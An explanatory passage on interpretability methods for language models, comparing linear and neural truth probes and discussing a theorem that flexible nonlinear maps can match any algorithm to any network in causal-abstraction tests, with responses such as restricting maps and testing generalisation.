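Some of the advantage of nonlinear probes can come from poorly fitted linear ones. LDA estimates a covariance matrix with millions of entries. On Llama, fitting LDA to 1.22 million examples instead of 20,000 raised its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.56 to 0.61 and closed 41% of the gap to the neural probe. Lee and colleagues had argued that a method for stabilising the covariance estimate removes most of the gap, but with the full data the method added at most 0.01 to the AUROC. All three models are small, and the gap might shrink with size, because earlier work suggests that larger models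 represent truth more linearly.

### Whether the neural probe multiplies

The labels in this study have the same structure as the four points. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1, and "True" counts as 1 and "False" as −1, the label is the product of the two numbers. If the activations stored only these two numbers, along separate directions and with symmetric noise, every linear probe would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because its scores for each label would be symmetric around the same value. LDA's AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71 on TriviaQA therefore shows that the activations already contain part of the comparison in linear form.

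The neural probe's extra 0.05 to 0.10 may arise because the activations contain more of the comparison in a nonlinear form, or because the probe multiplies the two numbers itself. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled this. If the probe does multiply, the balanced labels no longer protect it from shortcuts. Unlike a linear probe, it could, for instance, multiply the added word by the length of the answer and do better than chance whenever length is related to correctness.

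Compression affected how well the neural probe transferred. Bhandari and colleagues kept only the leading 32 of Gemma's 2,304 directions, using a method much like PCA, and retrained the probe. The retrained probe kept 82% of its above-chance performance on TriviaQA but only 26% on PopQA. With 256 directions, it kept all of its performance on PopQA. A short code can therefore look adequate on the training data and still lose information that is necessary for probing other data.

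### Matching any algorithm to any network

Because a probe only reads activations, researchers often look for stronger evidence by changing them. They propose an algorithm that the network might follow and try to find its intermediate variables in the activations. Take the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike in the sense that both match or both don't. One possible algorithm computes v₁ ("the first pair matches") and v₂ ("the second pair matches"), then checks whether they are equal. To test whether a network follows it, a researcher trains an invertible map φ from activations to new coordinates and reserves some of these coordinates for each variable. The test has four steps:

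1. Run the network on two inputs and apply φ to both activations.
2. Copy the coordinates for v₁ from the second input into the first.
3. Apply the inverse of φ and let the network continue from the resulting activation.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm gives for the first input with v₁ taken from the second.

For example, if both pairs match in the first input, the network should answer yes. If the first pair in the second input does not match, the copying step should change the answer to no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that the network passes. Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations, in effect assuming that the network stores each variable in its own flat subspace.

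The theorem mentioned earlier from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that an arbitrary invertible φ can match any algorithm to any network, rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer. The paper proves that this is almost certain for a transformer with random starting weights.
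- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it. This can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though it seems to hold approximately in practice.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. Because the inputs are countable, only countably many activations can occur at a layer. There are uncountably many real numbers, so φ can ensure that no two activations share a value in any coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so any coordinate the researcher reserves for v₁ determines its value.

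Copying a coordinate from one input to another usually creates a combination that no real input produces, but the algorithm still prescribes an output for it. Because the network is continuous, uncountably many activations lead to that output, and real inputs use only countably many of them. The inverse of φ can therefore send each such combination to its own unused activation with the right output. The network then passes every test, regardless of how it solves the task. In effect, φ is a look-up table that contains the algorithm, and the network only turns the activations it receives into outputs.

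Such a table may be impossible to learn in practice. In one test, a small network decided whether two pairs of vectors were alike in the sense above, and the proposed algorithm stored the first vector. A neural-network version of φ reached over 99% accuracy when trained on 1,000 examples. When trained on 1.28 million, it did not get above 55%, even on those examples.

### Near-perfect matches in untrained networks

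For other algorithms, flexible maps were easy to learn, even when the network could not do the task. The theorem doesn't cover such networks, so these results are separate evidence. In an untrained network for the two-pairs task, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy for the algorithm with v₁ and v₂.

The results were more striking for language models, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come up in the same order the second time. The experiment used Pythia models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and trained φ on a million interventions. With a neural-network φ, the match was almost perfect in untrained models of all four sizes, even on sentences that φ had not seen. A linear φ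 came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

This problem differs from the loss of readability in kernel PCA. A kernel component is hard to trace, but the data determine it once the kernel is chosen. With a nonlinear map trained to match an algorithm, we know what each coordinate is supposed to mean, but the match would probably also have succeeded on a network that works quite differently. Similarly, different sets of latents can fit the same data equally well in a VAE.

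A probe's success is weaker evidence that a network represents a property if the probe often succeeds when the network does not. Suppose a linear probe succeeds 90% of the time when a network represents the property and 30% of the time when it does not. A success then triples the odds that the network represents the property. If a more flexible probe succeeds 99% and 95% of the time in the same two cases, a success multiplies the odds by only about 1.04, so it is almost no evidence about the network even though the probe succeeds more often.

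### Restricting the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. This is reasonable because the next layer of a network usually begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily use information that a linear map can read. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, add that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores an algorithm's variable in nonlinear form.

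Geiger and colleagues describe smaller recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position. A linear map would miss this. A researcher who allows only linear maps also cannot use the results to test whether representations are linear. Quadratic latents are a possible compromise. Even linear maps can add something of their own, since in the Pythia experiments they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

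Researchers can report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map instead of fixing one type of map, much as kernel analysis of layers reports the error for each number of components. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers did so only after the model had begun to learn the task. The complexity needed for a match therefore fell during training, which is better evidence of learned structure than any single score.

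It is harder to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy is worth. One proposal from earlier research on probes is to measure both in bits, as the length of the message needed to describe the probe and correct its errors. But the length of the description depends on the coding scheme, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that research on probes never settled the question.

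### Testing on new cases

Generalisation is a more demanding test. In the first Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in training. With entirely new names, the nonlinear map no longer worked on the untrained model but still matched perfectly on the trained one, where a linear map also did fairly well. The match in the untrained model had apparently depended on particular names.

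Geiger and colleagues regard this kind of test as central. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any object carries out any computation if one may map physical states to computational states freely enough. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a weak sense, since the map would in principle give full control over it. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training. For example, if a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches, the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which locating such variables with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

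A probe's success on new data can rule out memorisation, but the probe may still be computing the property itself. For example, a probe that multiplies h₁ by h₂ will work on any new text for which the network stores these two numbers. The neural probe's success on unseen datasets therefore does not show whether the language models or the probe did the multiplication.

For the four points, a researcher can test whether the network uses the product h₁h₂ without training a nonlinear map, by moving the activation from one point to another and observing the output. If the output depends on the product, it should be the same at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but different at (1, −1). If the output changes whenever h₁ changes and never when only h₂ does, the network is not using the product to produce it, no matter how well a probe can predict the product.
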